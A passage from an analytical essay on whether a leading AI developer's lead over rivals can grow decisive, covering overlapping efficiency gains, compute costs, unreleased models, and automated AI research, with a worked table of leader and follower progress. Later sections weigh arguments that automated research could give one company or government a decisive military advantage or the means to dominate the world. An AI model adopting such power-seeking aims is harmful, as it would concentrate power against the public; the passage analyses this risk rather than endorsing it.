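In practice the thirteen gains would probably add up to less. Gundlach and colleagues tested a group of published improvements and found that together they saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects predicted 21.7. If the thirteen gains overlapped to the same degree, they would save a factor of about five, or one year of compute growth. Rivals also find small gains of their own, so the leader's advantage is only the difference between its gains and theirs.

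In 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did worse on some tests than the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may be because DeepSeek had data or methods that Nvidia lacked. Anyone can download V4 Flash, but no one can tell from its parameters what data or methods produced it. Nvidia's difficulties in pretraining could also explain the result.

Some methods work better the more compute a developer has. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. Two such changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction. A small laboratory that tests such a method may see too little benefit to pursue it. The Meta-led study of reinforcement learning found the same problem with larger batches and longer answers.

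Cost can also hold back a rival that knows all the algorithmic secrets. If a run costs $1 billion and the rival can spend $100 million, it would take 17 months to close the gap with compute that grows fivefold a year. That lead would come from chips, so security around the algorithm would not protect or shorten it.

**Unreleased models.** Keeping a model private stops rivals from distilling it or studying its answers. It offers less protection if the company announces the result, as the quick imitation of AlphaFold 2 showed. In mid-2025 OpenAI reported success at olympiad mathematics, using what Epoch AI described as general techniques for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek published a way to train models on proofs that November, and by September 2026 anyone could download an open recipe for gold-medal performance. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used the same techniques, but DeepSeek's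 paper again came only about four months after the announcement.

Withholding methods could matter more if the followers also stop publishing, because a method known to two or three companies would still be secret from everyone else. Most of the open reproductions relied on DeepSeek's paper or its models. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was keeping its best models closed and that Meta had reportedly planned to do the same with its next generation, though Meta then said it would eventually offer open versions.

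### A lead when AI does the research

All these estimates assume that the leader and its rivals make about the same progress in a month of work. That would no longer hold if the leader's models could do much of its research. Amodei gives this as a reason a temporary lead might become durable.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it automates its research and triples its pace, and the follower does the same four months later. The table shows progress in months at the old pace.

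| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 28 | 16 | 12 |

The four-month lead now contains as much progress as twelve months did at the old rate. It is still four months long, since the follower reaches the leader's month-4 position in month 8. But the leader's technology is now further ahead at any given moment, which is what matters in a conflict.

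The result reverses if published discoveries triple everyone's pace while the leader's private stock of ideas stays the same size. Its four months of ideas then give it a lead of only 40 days, because the follower gets through them three times as fast. Kokotajlo missed this in his original argument for a decisive advantage, and he withdrew the argument because of it in his later review. He compares the companies to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the time between them stays the same. If a strong wind supplies 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

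Automated research favours the leader only if the leader keeps most of the resulting discoveries to itself. This is more plausible for a company whose models make the discoveries on its own computers than for one that depends on public research. The o1 case doesn't narrow the wide range of possible outcomes much, because nobody had automated research in 2024.

Even twelve months of progress may fall far short of a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argued from military history that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead over the rest of the world would have been enough to conquer it. A four-month lead would amount to 30 years of progress only if the pace rose 90-fold. His comparison is loose, since it concerns ships, aircraft and whole economies, which advanced much more slowly than AI already does, but it suggests that tripling the pace would be far too little.

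Aschenbrenner's *the free world must prevail* describes a way that much larger speed-ups might happen. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on military technology and make decades of progress quickly, and he expects those with such systems to dominate those without them. The leader would still have to build the weapons, which takes factories and time, and rivals could notice and respond. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have its own bomb until four years after the United States, but the United States did not use those years to take over the world.

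Shorter leads could also matter for safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a company one or two years ahead could pause for six months to make a dangerous system safe, while one a month or two ahead could not risk it. The four-month lag between o1 and R1 would leave little room for such a pause.

### Whether the feedback has started

In April 2026 an Epoch AI analyst judged, from impression rather than measurement, that the leaders' use of their own models for research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and predicts rapid gains, mostly from better software, and a higher risk that one company or government gets a decisive advantage.

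Limited compute could slow the feedback from automating AI research. AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments, and a thousand automated researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for processors to test those ideas. This would limit the leader's acceleration, but it would limit a follower with a tenth of the compute even more.

The lags measured so far cannot show whether the feedback has begun. Open-weight models stayed roughly three to seven months behind through 2026, but the lag could stay in that range even if the leaders were accelerating away. In the example above, the follower is exactly four months behind both before and after research speeds up, while the gap in what the two companies can do triples. To detect the change, testers would have to measure how much the best models improve each month and how much of that improvement reaches competitors.
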